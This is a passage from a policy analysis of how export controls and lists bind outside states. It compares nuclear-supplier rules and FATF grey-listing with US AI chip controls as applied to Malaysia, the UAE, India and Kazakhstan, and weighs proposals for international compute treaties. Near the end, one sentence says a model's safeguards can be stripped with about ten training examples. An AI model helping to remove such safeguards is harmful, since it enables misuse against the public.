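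The Warsaw condition changed nothing for most buyers, because the treaty they had ratified already required the same inspections. It put new pressure only on the few states outside the treaty. Argentina and Brazil accepted full inspections in December 1991, four months before the Warsaw meeting. Germany, an important supplier to both, had announced in 1990 that it would require them. But both countries had replaced military governments in the 1980s and had begun opening nuclear sites to each other, so they might have accepted inspections without pressure from suppliers. India, Pakistan and Israel refused full inspections and so gave up most legal nuclear imports.

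### The exception for India

India could refuse because it had its own uranium and could build its own reactors. But the uranium was scarce and of poor quality, and by 2008 India's reactors were running at only about half capacity for lack of fuel.

The United States decided in 2005 to bring India back into nuclear trade. India agreed to separate its civilian plants from its military ones and to put 14 of its 22 reactors under IAEA safeguards. It also promised to continue its voluntary halt to nuclear tests and to follow the Nuclear Suppliers Group's export guidelines. India did not join the treaty or open its weapons plants to inspection. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand could block an exemption because the group decides by consensus. They held out until the last day but gave way under American pressure, and on 6 September 2008 the group exempted India from the full-scope condition.

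India therefore adopted part of a rule it had rejected for decades, in return for fuel. The government did not need parliament's approval for the nuclear agreement with Washington, but its left-wing allies withdrew their support over the deal, and it survived a confidence vote in July 2008 by only 275 to 256.

Pakistan asked for the same treatment and did not get it, partly because the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan had sold nuclear technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. India also offered a much larger market, and Washington wanted it as a partner. Both countries have since applied to join the group, which has turned them down because they are outside the treaty, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. India can now buy under the guidelines and promises to follow them, but it has no vote on changes to them.

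The group's own members have also weakened the condition. China joined in 2004 and later sold Pakistan two more reactors, saying that an earlier agreement covered them. Other members objected but could not stop the sale.

### How the money-laundering lists work

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. The G7 countries created it in 1989 with the European Commission and eight other states, and it now has about 40 members. Lawfare describes it as a Paris-based body of 65 people. Its standards are not legally binding, but most countries outside it belong to regional bodies that have promised to follow them. Julia Morse, a political scientist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, said at the UCLA Burkle Center that those promises involved some early coercion.

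Assessors from other governments and international organisations grade each country's laws and how well they work in practice. A country with enough failing grades becomes eligible for listing and has some time to improve. FATF announces its decisions three times a year. Countries on the grey list have committed to fix their problems "within agreed timeframes" (FATF, *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring*, 2022). Countries on the black list have not cooperated enough, and FATF asks all governments to require extra checks on transactions with them. For Iran and North Korea it also asks for countermeasures.

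Any pressure the FATF grey list creates comes mostly from banks, since FATF does not ask anyone to restrict business with the countries on it. Regulators fine banks that fail to screen risky customers, and Morse put fines for failures in money-laundering controls at close to $2 billion for 2021. Banks that score their customers for risk need a simple measure of each country's risk, and the grey list provides one. Transfers from a listed country may then take longer and cost more, and some banks stop serving the country because the business isn't worth the trouble. The EU keeps its own list of high-risk countries, which largely follows FATF's and legally requires European banks to make extra checks.

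### Did listing change laws?

Morse counts fewer than 10 countries that had made terrorist financing a crime in 2001, about 20 with strong laws against it in 2009, and more than 100 with strong laws in 2015. In September 2001 the UN Security Council ordered every state to criminalise it, but most passed weak laws or none. Most of the strong laws came after FATF began issuing its current lists in February 2010. The lists have no legal force, but they seem to have achieved more in six years than the binding resolution had in eight.

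We cannot tell from the counts how many countries would have acted anyway, since these countries were also receiving training and advice on drafting such laws. The histories of individual countries are more useful. In October 2012 FATF threatened to suspend Turkey's membership on 22 February 2013 unless it passed an adequate law, and the Turkish parliament passed one on 7 February. The timing leaves little doubt that the threat was the reason. But Turkey had been a member since 1991, so it was not an outsider to the standards.

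The Philippines was an outsider to FATF. In Morse's account, foreign bank lending to the country barely changed when FATF first grey-listed it, then fell steeply when FATF threatened to move it to a worse category. Companies that handle money sent home by Filipinos abroad pressed for reform, and the Philippine Congress passed a law against terrorist financing in June 2012. Morse found that banks in several countries likewise asked for stricter regulation of themselves because listing hurt their business.

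Such pressure led Pakistan's government to override objections in parliament. FATF grey-listed the country in June 2018. In August 2020 the opposition-controlled Senate rejected two bills that the government had written to meet FATF's demands. The government passed them in September at a joint sitting of both houses, where it had the votes. Pakistan left the grey list in October 2022. The case fairly clearly passes the test for an effectively binding rule, because the government changed the law over the Senate's objections and said openly that it was doing so to avoid the black list.

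A new law may still change little in practice. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, an Inter-American Development Bank working paper by Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), cites research arguing that listing can trap developing countries in cycles of superficial compliance. Lagarda and Verastegui also note that their own evidence is about the movement of money and does not show whether money laundering fell.

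### What a grey listing costs

Estimates of the financial damage vary widely. One of the largest comes from *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), an International Monetary Fund working paper. It uses quarterly data for 2000 to 2017 on 81 mostly emerging and developing countries, 28 of which FATF had grey-listed.

Their main problem was that countries with weak institutions are more likely to end up on the list and also more likely to lose investment for other reasons. A researcher can adjust for those reasons, but there are a great many candidates, from exchange rates to American interest rates. Kida and Paetzold had 2,842 possible control variables, far too many to include at once. They chose among them with a method called lasso, which finds the coefficients that minimise

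(average squared error) + λ × (sum of the absolute sizes of the coefficients)

The second term penalises every variable that stays in the model, so those that explain little drop out. A larger λ removes more. Kida and Paetzold ran the selection twice, first for the variables that best predict capital inflows and then for those that best predict grey-listing. They put every variable chosen in either round into an ordinary regression, together with an indicator for grey-listing. Selecting twice reduces the risk of leaving out a variable that affects both inflows and grey-listing.

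They estimated that capital inflows fell by 7.6% of GDP, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.6% to 10.5%. Direct investment, portfolio investment and other inflows such as bank loans each fell by about 3% or somewhat more. These figures refer to quarterly GDP, so a country that produces $100 billion a year, or $25 billion a quarter, would lose about $1.9 billion in inflows in a quarter.

The estimate depends on the length of the period studied around the announcement. With one quarter on either side, the fall was 4.8%, and with four quarters it was 8.2%. The main estimate uses three quarters on either side, so it includes months before the announcement when investors may have been reacting to the problems that led to the listing. Only 0.7% of the observations were grey-listings, which also makes the estimate less certain, though it changed little when Kida and Paetzold rebalanced the sample.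 In their simpler comparison, inflows recovered within the year, which suggests some investors overreacted at first.

Lagarda and Verastegui tried to separate the effect of the formal listing from the effect of what investors already knew. They compared flows just before and just after FATF published its decision and found that inflows fell by 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. Their other estimates put the loss over the surrounding quarters at 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP, or $325 million to $650 million for the same hypothetical country. This is between a sixth and a third of Kida and Paetzold's figure. They also found that countries recovered only 40% to 70% of the loss after FATF removed them from the list, probably because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have closed.

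Other results are weaker still. In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, Morse (2019) argued that banks and investors restrict listed countries' access to capital, and estimated that listing cut the growth of cross-border bank lending by around 15%. The model included only ten listed countries because of missing data. Political scientists later reran it with all 47 countries listed in the period and 88 that FATF had never listed, and found a fall of under 3%, statistically indistinguishable from zero. They also found no consistent effect on foreign investment or World Bank aid.

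*Economic impact of FATF Greylisting* (2024), a study from La Trobe University in Australia, may explain some of the disagreement. It found mostly negative correlations between listing and economic indicators from 2008 to 2015, but some positive ones afterward. From February 2016, FATF listed only countries that had committed to an action plan, so investors could read a listing partly as a promise of reform.

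Listing probably reduces inflows for a while, by an amount nearer to Lagarda and Verastegui's estimate than to Kida and Paetzold's. Yet governments have passed laws as if the loss were large and certain. In the compliance formula, p is the government's estimate of the chance of a cut-off, so a government that overestimates the danger will comply with a rule it could have ignored with fairly little loss. Banks that lobby their own ministers have little reason to correct the mistake.

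### What carries over to AI chips

The comparison with AI chips depends mainly on how outsiders can earn better treatment and on where the main rival supplier stands.

| System | Who can cut an outsider off | What earns better treatment | Position of the main rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoCom, 1980s | The United States, largely alone | Five known elements, rewarded in steps | The target, with little advanced technology to sell |
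| Nuclear Suppliers Group | Supplier governments, through export licences | Inspection of all nuclear sites, or an exception | Inside: the Soviet Union from the start, China since 2004 |
| FATF | Banks, through their own checks | An agreed plan of action | Inside: China since 2007 |
| AI chips, late 2026 | BIS, with suppliers checking customers | No published standard | Outside, and developing its own chips |

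In the 1980s, third countries knew which five things CoCom wanted from them, and a grey-listed country has a list of tasks to complete. BIS has published no such list for AI chips, so a minister in Brasília or Jakarta cannot promise companies that a new law will bring them chips, which weakens the incentive to reform. CoCom's system partly shared this fault, since Singapore adopted controls and gained little from doing so.

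Private companies are likely to be stricter than the rules require, as banks are with grey-listed countries. A chip supplier that risks prosecution over one customer has a similar reason to avoid a whole country. Countries recover slowly after FATF removes them from its list, which suggests that access to compute may also return slowly after a government lifts a restriction. This has already happened once on a small scale, when Anthropic restored its more powerful model only to American organisations after the Commerce Department withdrew its controls.

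The India exception resembles the promotion of the United Arab Emirates in July 2026. Both countries got terms that others with similar policies could not, because Washington valued them for reasons beyond export control. The main difference is that 45 governments had to accept India's exception, and three small states could at least delay it, while no other government had a vote on the Emirates' promotion.

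The biggest difference between AI chips and nuclear fuel is how long a country can hold out against export restrictions. India held out for 34 years after its first nuclear test, using its own uranium and reactors that ran for decades. A data centre's chips fall behind within about five years, and no importing country can yet make replacements. A country that rents its compute would have even less time, much like one that depends on foreign banks.

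China's position could matter more than any of this. The suppliers' condition of 1992 worked better than Canada's and America's earlier ones because the main nuclear exporters, including Russia, had all agreed to it. Exporters of AI chips have no such agreement, and a country that American suppliers refuse can turn to Huawei, as Argentina turned to West Germany. Huawei is a limited alternative for now, but as its chips improve, importers may get lenient treatment, as Finland did, because strict terms would push them towards the rival that the controls are meant to contain.

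## How non-drafting states have responded

Malaysia has already tried turning to Huawei. On 19 May 2025 a deputy minister announced that the country would run a national AI project on 3,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips. Her office withdrew the statement the next day, and the trade ministry said the project was private and the government had not endorsed it. Six days before the announcement, the US Bureau of Industry and Security had warned that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world could break American export law, because Huawei had probably relied on American technology to make them. No Malaysian official cited the warning as the reason for the withdrawal, but it seems the most likely explanation for such a quick reversal.

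Other governments have complied, bargained, joined both sides or looked for different suppliers. A rule effectively binds a government only if the government changes its law or conduct to keep access to something a drafting state controls, and would not have made the change anyway. Chip rules, offers of investment and security ties often push governments toward the same change, so the order of events is usually the best evidence of which one caused it.

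### Malaysia's permits and its planned disclosure law

On 14 July 2025 Malaysia's trade ministry ordered anyone exporting high-performance American AI chips, or moving them through the country, to get a permit. The ministry relied on section 12 of the Strategic Trade Act 2010, a "catch-all" clause for unlisted goods that might contribute to weapons of mass destruction, according to Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips*. A trader with grounds to suspect misuse must notify the authorities at least 30 days in advance, The Star reported in *Malaysia tightens export controls on US-origin AI chips* (2025). Because the clause already existed, the ministry could act by directive without a vote in parliament.

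Malaysia's permit directive covers only AI chips of American origin. A Chinese chip of the same power could leave the country without the permit, which makes little sense if the ministry's main worry was weapons. The ministry said it was closing "regulatory gaps", and SpaceDaily's *Malaysia clamps down on export, transit of US-made AI chips* (2025) notes that Washington had already voiced concern about such shipments.

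| Date | In Washington | In Kuala Lumpur |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Officials ask Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips | The trade minister promises tighter rules |
| 4 July 2025 | The press reports a draft rule requiring licences for chips going to Malaysia and Thailand | |
| 14 July 2025 | | The ministry introduces permits |
| 26 October 2025 | The two governments sign a trade agreement | Malaysia promises to align its export controls |
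| 12 November 2026 | Congress and officials are pressing for tighter controls after a scandal over Nvidia chips | The trade minister announces a disclosure law for data centres |
| 19 November 2026 | The BIS rule requiring licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia takes effect | |
| 25 November 2026 | | The second finance minister says "We will comply" |

Malaysia probably introduced the permits at least partly to keep its easy access to chips. It changed its rules ten days after learning that it might lose that access, and until then it had let the same chips leave freely. But on 7 July President Trump also threatened a 25% duty on Malaysian goods from 1 August, and a concession on chips would have helped in tariff negotiations too. Malaysia may therefore have been protecting its sales to America as much as its supply of chips.

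Washington did not issue the draft rule that summer. If the permits were part of the reason, they gave Malaysia about sixteen more months before BIS imposed the licence requirement.

The trade agreement of October 2025 is different because Malaysia signed it and it was meant to bind the country. Under Article 5.2, Malaysia would align with American export controls and keep its companies from undermining them. The agreement's standing has been doubtful since February 2026, when the US Supreme Court struck down the emergency tariffs that the agreement was meant to reduce.

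The planned disclosure law would go further than the permits. Data centres would have to report their electricity use and how many graphics processors (GPUs, the type of chip Nvidia sells for AI) they import, according to Reuters' *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, later said the requirement would apply only to GPUs subject to American export controls, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). If the bill keeps that wording, BIS could extend Malaysia's reporting requirement by adding a chip to its own list. The government expects to introduce the bill in parliament in 2027.

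The law's power-disclosure requirement has a plausible domestic purpose. Operators often reserve more electricity than they use, and the government intends to bill them for the full amount they reserve. The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026) reports that a centre that books 100 megawatts and uses 50 would pay for all 100. Malaysia might well have collected the power figures without American pressure. The chip figures are harder to explain by domestic needs, since Johari linked them to American restrictions.

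The rules may not change much in practice. Malaysia requires no licence to import AI chips and does not make data centres reveal their end users, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. So for over a year the state controlled chip exports without a record of chip imports. Johari told parliament on 1 December, "We do not even know who is importing these chips" (Hindustan Times, *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*). He had asked Washington for a list of buyers. On 19 November a deputy minister had promised to review past shipments with help from customs (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*), but the lack of import records will make that difficult.

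Malaysia has pledged to tell data centres not to host the companies that BIS blacklisted in November, lease them space or provide them with any service, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. In this respect Malaysia has gone further than the American Entity List, which restricts only what suppliers may send to a listed company. Banks similarly restrict services to customers from grey-listed countries.

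Compliance could be expensive for Malaysia, because people in the industry estimate that about half of its 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market. Defiance could put future investment at risk. Data centres and cloud projects made up RM123.5 billion of the investment that Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026, over a third of the total. The Malaysian bank CIMB estimated that the American restrictions could cut growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points, or roughly RM4 billion in an economy of about RM2 trillion, in its worst case, a six-month disruption with a quarter of construction postponed. A government worried about losing the next few years of data-centre and cloud investment would give far more weight to an American refusal than CIMB's estimate alone would justify.

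### What the United Arab Emirates conceded

The Emirati company G42 made its most important concession, giving up Chinese hardware, before there was any partnership to join. In October 2023 BIS extended its licence requirement for advanced chips to the Gulf states. That December G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the *Financial Times* that the company would phase out the hardware because it could not work with both sides. Early in 2024 its investment arm sold its stakes in Chinese companies, including TikTok's owner, ByteDance. Microsoft then invested $1.5 billion in G42 under a binding agreement that gave assurances to the US and Emirati governments.

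G42 had worked closely with Huawei for years and had shown no sign of stopping. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, so the company's decision was nearly a state decision. This case meets all three parts of the test, and the chip rule was the deciding factor.

The partnership of May 2025 was more of an exchange. During President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi, the two governments announced a planned 5-gigawatt data-centre campus there. The UAE agreed to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. It also promised to bring its national security regulations closer to American ones, including protections against the diversion of technology. Little is public about any changes it has made to its own law since then.

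Even so, the chips came slowly. The Commerce Department granted the first licences in the autumn, after the two sides agreed on plans for Emirati investment. In November 2025 it approved up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for G42. The Emirates joined Pax Silica two months later, as its ninth signatory according to the Hudson Institute (2026).

In most of these cases the United States or its companies offer to invest in the other country. The Emirates instead invested in the United States, and few other governments could have matched that investment. Security ties explain why the terms kept improving. The Commerce Department cited the Emirates' help against Iran as a main reason for promoting the country in July 2026. But BIS still attached a condition, and the Emirates may have to let G42 become an American company to keep its approval.

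### India's signature

India signed the Pax Silica Declaration in New Delhi on 20 February 2026. BIS had abandoned the AI Diffusion Framework nine months earlier, so India did not need to sign to avoid the framework's cap on AI chip exports.

The better explanation is the wider quarrel between the two governments. In August 2025 the United States had raised its tariff on most Indian goods to 50%, half of it a penalty for buying Russian oil. In early February 2026 the two governments agreed to cut the rate to 18% and said they would trade more technology, including GPUs. India signed the declaration two weeks later. Bloomberg Government's *India Formally Joins US-Led Pact on Supply Chain Security* (2026) presented the signing as another sign that relations were recovering after a turbulent year.

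Gruber's idea of go-it-alone power may also explain a little of India's decision to join. Washington had left India out of the December launch, and opposition politicians criticised the Indian government for it. In January the American ambassador announced that India would be invited, and the government accepted within weeks.

Investment does not seem to have depended on India's signature. Google announced $15 billion for a data-centre hub in Andhra Pradesh in October 2025. In December, Microsoft promised $17.5 billion and Amazon $35 billion, though Amazon's figure covers all its Indian business. All three made these commitments while India was outside the group and facing the 50% tariff.

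India did not have to change its export law either, because it had joined the Wassenaar Arrangement in 2017 and already controlled the goods on that group's lists. Its case therefore fails the first part of the test. India was an original signatory of the San Francisco Declaration, whose text Tulsa Today published, so it may now have some influence over what the working groups produce.

### Kazakhstan joins both sides

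Kazakhstan's AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed the Pax Silica Declaration and the Joint Statement in Washington on 25 June 2026, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the Pax Silica Initiative* (2026). On 16 July, in Shanghai, he signed the agreement that founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO).

China's premier had proposed WAICO a year earlier. Twenty-nine countries signed, including Brazil, Egypt, Indonesia, Pakistan, Russia and all five Central Asian states. WAICO's stated aims are to promote safe and inclusive AI, narrow the gap between rich and poor countries and develop common approaches to governance. The agreement creates an intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai, so it is presumably a treaty that some signatories will have to ratify. That would make it a more formal instrument than the Pax Silica Declaration,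 though it seems to require little of members so far.

Most accounts describe Kazakhstan as the only country in both Pax Silica and WAICO. The Astana Times' *Why Kazakhstan’s WAICO Membership Matters for Its AI Ambitions* (2026) also lists Qatar, a Pax Silica member since January, among WAICO's founders. This is probably a mistake, since Reuters and *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, both count only Kazakhstan.

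Kazakhstan hoped Pax Silica would bring investment and technology transfer in semiconductors, batteries and mineral processing, according to The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan Joins US-Led Pax Silica Initiative to Advance AI Economy* (2026). It wanted to help write international standards through WAICO, and offered to host the first meeting and a regional office. Kazakhstan had no say in the American texts, so it had some reason to join an organisation whose rules were still unwritten.

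#### The draft letter of August 2026

On 14 August Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter telling the 35 signatories of the Joint Statement that they could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives" that had conflicting expectations (*US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race*, The Straits Times). The draft did not name China, but an American official told Reuters that "you can't have it both ways". Countries that joined WAICO would face exclusion from the American coalition.

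The drafters also described signing the declaration as "a commitment", although the declaration has no clause against joining other groups. If Washington sent the letter, it would be adding a condition that Kazakhstan had not seen when it signed. Countries that accept a vague text they did not write take this risk, because the drafting state can later say what the text requires.

Washington had still not sent the letter as of 9 November, and its wording might change, according to Alekeyev (2026) in *Kazakhstan Turns Its Dual AI Partnerships Into Regional Security Agenda*. There is no public evidence that Kazakhstan has received a formal demand to choose, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan Prepares for China Investment Forum While Pursuing U.S. AI Ties* (2026). But American officials seem to have raised the subject in person. Azattyq Asia's *Pax Silica или WAICO* (2026) cites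 a report by the news site Cronos.Asia that Paul Kapur, the assistant secretary of state for the region, expressed concern in Astana in late August about Kazakhstan's part in two "mutually exclusive" initiatives.

Kazakhstan continued to cooperate with China on AI after the Reuters report. Four days later, the two countries' academies of sciences agreed to build a joint AI platform for research. Before a regional summit, President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev told the Chinese news agency Xinhua that AI should not become an instrument of "geopolitical confrontation and pressure" and that his country's approach matched Beijing's. Nobody has shown that he was responding to the letter, and the government has not commented on it publicly.

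Uzbekistan, which belongs to WAICO but not to Pax Silica, was more direct. Eurasianet's *US effort to pressure Central Asian states on AI development falling flat* (2026) quotes Bobur Khodjaev, an aide to the Uzbek president, as saying that American companies had the most advanced chips and models while China's open models were much cheaper. "And we would like to have access to both," he added.

#### Why the letter had so little effect

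On present evidence, the draft letter has not bound Kazakhstan, which has changed no law and left neither group. One reason is that Kazakhstan would lose little by being excluded from Pax Silica. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that in July the State Department invited bids for three grants of $1 million to $50 million from the Pax Silica fund, for a system to speed up shipments, which it will test first in Panama's ports. In the same month, Kazakh and Chinese companies signed more than 70 agreements with a stated value of over $15 billion. Companies usually spend less than they announce, but the gap between these agreements and the grants is very wide.

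Kazakhstan depends much more on American chips than on Pax Silica. Both of its national supercomputers run on Nvidia H200s, and the first opened late because the government had to wait for an American export licence. Firebird, an American developer that works with Nvidia, plans a $10 billion site at Ekibastuz with 100,000 GPUs. Kazakhstan needs licences for those chips whether or not it belongs to Pax Silica.

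The agreements with Chinese companies also cover the Ekibastuz site. If Firebird rented computing power there to Chinese customers, the November 2026 rule would require a specific licence above 12 million TPP, which is about 200 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or 0.2% of the planned site. BIS can therefore use its licences to limit China's use of Ekibastuz even if Kazakhstan stays in WAICO.

In the compliance formula, Kazakhstan can reasonably put the chance of losing its chips over WAICO membership quite low, because Washington has hesitated for months over sending a letter. If BIS refused a licence for Ekibastuz and gave WAICO as the reason, that estimate would rise at once. Kazakhstan's behaviour would show how much it values its second membership only after such a refusal.

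### How far substitutes replace American supply

Kazakhstan can play the United States and China against each other only to the extent that China can supply what the United States might withhold. China's ability to do so differs a great deal between chips and models.

The best current figures for chips come from the first report of the UN's scientific panel on AI, as summarised by Tanner and colleagues. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, China about 15%, and all other countries roughly 10%. These shares describe who has the machines, not who made the chips. Many Chinese machines and most of those in other countries use Nvidia chips, so Chinese-made chips must supply well under 15% of the total.

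China also has few AI chips to spare. In June 2025 the head of BIS told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, most of them for Chinese customers, while Nvidia was selling millions. Huawei has since planned large increases, but Chinese developers who cannot buy enough from Nvidia will probably take most of the additional chips. A foreign buyer would also have to consider the BIS warning that preceded Malaysia's retreat, since the United States claims jurisdiction over Huawei's chips as well as Nvidia's.

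Open-weight models are a much better substitute. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, found that Chinese developers accounted for about 17% of downloads of new open models in the year to August 2025, slightly ahead of American developers. The leading Chinese models trail the best American ones by some months, which matters little for translating documents or answering citizens' questions. A ministry that holds the weights can also keep using them after a foreign government changes its policy, unlike the users who lost access to Anthropic's models in June 2026.

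American open weights offer the same independence. Kazakhstan built two of its main Kazakh-language models, KazLLM and Sherkala, on weights that Meta had published, and built a third, AlemLLM, with the Chinese company 01.AI. Neither the American nor the Chinese government can take back weights that Kazakhstan has already downloaded, but access to future models is less certain. Reuters reports that China is considering limits on foreign access to some of its leading models, so a country that switched to Chinese AI to escape American control might face similar restrictions.

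The owners of regional computing projects could keep running their existing machines after an export cut-off, but they rely mostly on Nvidia chips, so they still need American approval for the next generation. India's government offers subsidised time on a pool of about 38,000 GPUs, and Europe's most powerful supercomputer, JUPITER in Germany, has some 24,000 Nvidia chips.

If a government moved every public service to Chinese open-weight models but still ran them on Nvidia chips, it would hardly reduce the exporting states' share of its compute (s in the compliance formula). The move would protect it from an order like the one on Anthropic's models, but would give it almost no protection against a refused chip licence.

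### Minerals as leverage

Non-drafting states can also control resources that the drafting states need. China produced about 270,000 tonnes of rare earths in 2025, nearly 70% of the world total, compared with 51,000 tonnes in the United States, according to Azattyq Asia. Manufacturers use these metals in magnets, hard drives and chipmaking machinery. China's share of refining is even higher, at about 80%, according to Mother Jones' *Tech Bros and the Trump administration are building an AI empire* (2026).

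China has used its position in rare earths against an American chip rule. On 9 October 2025, soon after BIS extended the Entity List's restrictions to listed firms' subsidiaries, China announced export controls on rare earths. The controls covered foreign-made goods containing tiny amounts of Chinese material, a method much like the American foreign direct product rule. After Trump and Xi Jinping met on 30 October, both governments suspended their measures for a year. The truce covered other subjects too, but the rare earth controls are probably why Washington shelved a new rule within weeks.

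The United States gets a very large share of its refined rare earths from China and would need years to build enough refineries of its own, so s and t in the compliance formula are both high. China showed in 2025 that it was willing to restrict supply, which raised p as well.

Most other mineral producers lack this power because they sell ore and China refines it. Kazakhstan's reserves helped it join Pax Silica. Jacob Helberg, who runs the initiative, and other American officials mentioned them when they welcomed the country. The reserves also gave Kazakhstan some protection, since expelling it would mean losing a supplier that Washington had just recruited. But Kazakhstan wants foreign money and technology to process its minerals at home. Until it has them, withholding the ore would cost it income and do the American AI industry little immediate harm.

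Indonesia has a stronger position, but in nickel, which matters much more for batteries and steel than for chips. It mines well over half of the world's nickel, and when it banned ore exports in 2020, foreign companies, mostly Chinese, built smelters there. Its dominance did not keep it off the BIS licence list in November 2026.

The Philippines, another large nickel producer, has accepted the American offer of investment. Mother Jones describes a planned 4,000-acre economic security zone about 70 miles north of Manila as the centrepiece of Pax Silica. If companies build refineries there, the Philippines would gain the industry that gives China its leverage, though in a project designed around American needs.

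Malaysia may have already given up some of its leverage. It hosts the largest rare-earth processing plant outside China, run by the Australian company Lynas, and has banned exports of unprocessed rare earths since January 2024 to attract more refining. In the October 2025 trade agreement, it promised not to ban or cap rare-earth exports to the United States, although ministers said the ban on raw material would stay. The agreement lowered tariffs but did not stop BIS from requiring licences for Malaysia's chips a year later.

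## Is it legitimate to bind states this way?

Malaysia tightened its own rules and still received a licence requirement, which looks like a poor bargain, though not necessarily an illegitimate one. A rule is legitimate if the people it governs have some reason to accept it besides the penalty for refusing, so a rule can be lawful and effective without being legitimate. Most of the pressure on Malaysia served American security and commerce. Some researchers would use the same kind of pressure to stop anyone from building dangerous AI. Malaysians might well share that aim, so these proposals offer the best chance of justifying binding states this way.

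### Proposals to exclude outsiders for the sake of safety

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies. It would set minimum standards, such as requiring a licence to train a model with more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (arithmetic steps) or to run a data centre with more than 1,000 suitable chips. It would then check whether each country had adopted the standards and could enforce them.

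Members would refuse to import goods whose supply chains contain AI from an uncertified country, and could also refuse to sell that country chips. A Kenyan furniture maker that designs chairs with a model trained in Nairobi would lose its customers in member countries until Kenya was certified. The import ban would therefore put pressure even on a country that bought all its chips from Huawei.

Trager and colleagues suggest making these restrictions a condition of each member's own certificate. Governments usually prefer to let others punish rule-breakers, but under this design a member that kept trading with an outsider would put its own status at risk, so enforcement would happen by default. The researchers admit that the arrangement could unravel if a few large markets left.

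Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) go much further in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that expects human extinction if anyone uses current methods to build AI smarter than humans at every task. Their draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a quarter of what the Chinese developer DeepSeek used for its R1 model. Runs above a hundredth of that limit would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Parties would have to keep every cluster of more than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000, in a monitored facility. The threshold in BIS's November 2026 rule is about 47 times higher.

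The United States and China would initially be the only members of the Executive Council, each with a veto. A country that stayed out of the treaty would face a presumption of denial if it tried to buy AI chips or the machines that make them. It could still rent computing power from the parties, under monitoring, though Scher and colleagues note that the parties could cut off that access too.

Article 1 of the agreement Scher and colleagues propose also reserves to parties the right to "own or operate" AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if nobody supervised them. An exporter that refuses a sale withholds its own goods, but states that forbid an outsider to run chips it already owns are giving it an order, which it has no duty to obey under the rule of consent. Scher and colleagues expect the parties to try diplomacy and sanctions first, then other ways of disrupting a dangerous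 project if those fail.

Other proposals would sell outsiders chips with conditions attached. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require exported advanced chips to include a means of verifying their location. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining export controls and production quotas with hardware that enforces limits on its own use. The proposal is for a global regime, but a single exporting state could use the same hardware. The draft treaty allows for chips that the Executive Council could disable remotely, which would leave a country that owns its chips as exposed to being cut off as one that rents them.

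### The case for binding outsiders

Defenders of binding states this way argue that AI can cause harm across borders. Trager and colleagues give the example of a biological or chemical agent that someone designs with AI and releases far away. Scher and colleagues think that a single superintelligence, built anywhere, could kill everyone. If they are right, a government that tolerates dangerous training puts foreigners at risk without their consent. Americans would have no more say over what a laboratory in Jakarta trained than Indonesians had over the American chip rule.

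This premise is strong, but it doesn't justify everything in the American rules. It supports limits on dangerous activities wherever they happen, whereas BIS looks mainly at who owns the customer and where the chips are going. A Brazilian weather service needs a licence for chips that an American company can buy at home for a training run of any size. The draft treaty avoids this inconsistency because the United States and China would accept the same ban as everyone else. When a government justifies limits by citing a danger that its own companies are most likely to create, other countries can reasonably ask it to accept those limits first.

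Exclusion may also move the danger elsewhere. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) argues that people who lose supervised access turn to smugglers, offshore providers and unmonitored models. Gomes advises the government of Brazil's Federal District and writes mainly about models with public weights, but extends the argument to chips. One example is a network that American prosecutors broke up in December 2025, which had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about eight months. At $25,000 each, that is roughly 6,400 chips, while Nvidia sells millions a year. Some buyers evidently evade the controls, but evasion on that scale hardly proves that the controls do more harm than good.

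Gomes makes a better case on software. Researchers have stripped a model's safeguards with as few as ten training examples, for less than $0.20. Chip controls can do little about that kind of misuse.

Defenders also say that the world cannot wait for a treaty that everyone ratifies. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped without enforcing the ban elsewhere, they estimate that the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Existing diplomacy gives little reason to expect a universal treaty sooner than that. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) describes many AI frameworks in which only a few states take part continuously and the commitments have no legal force.

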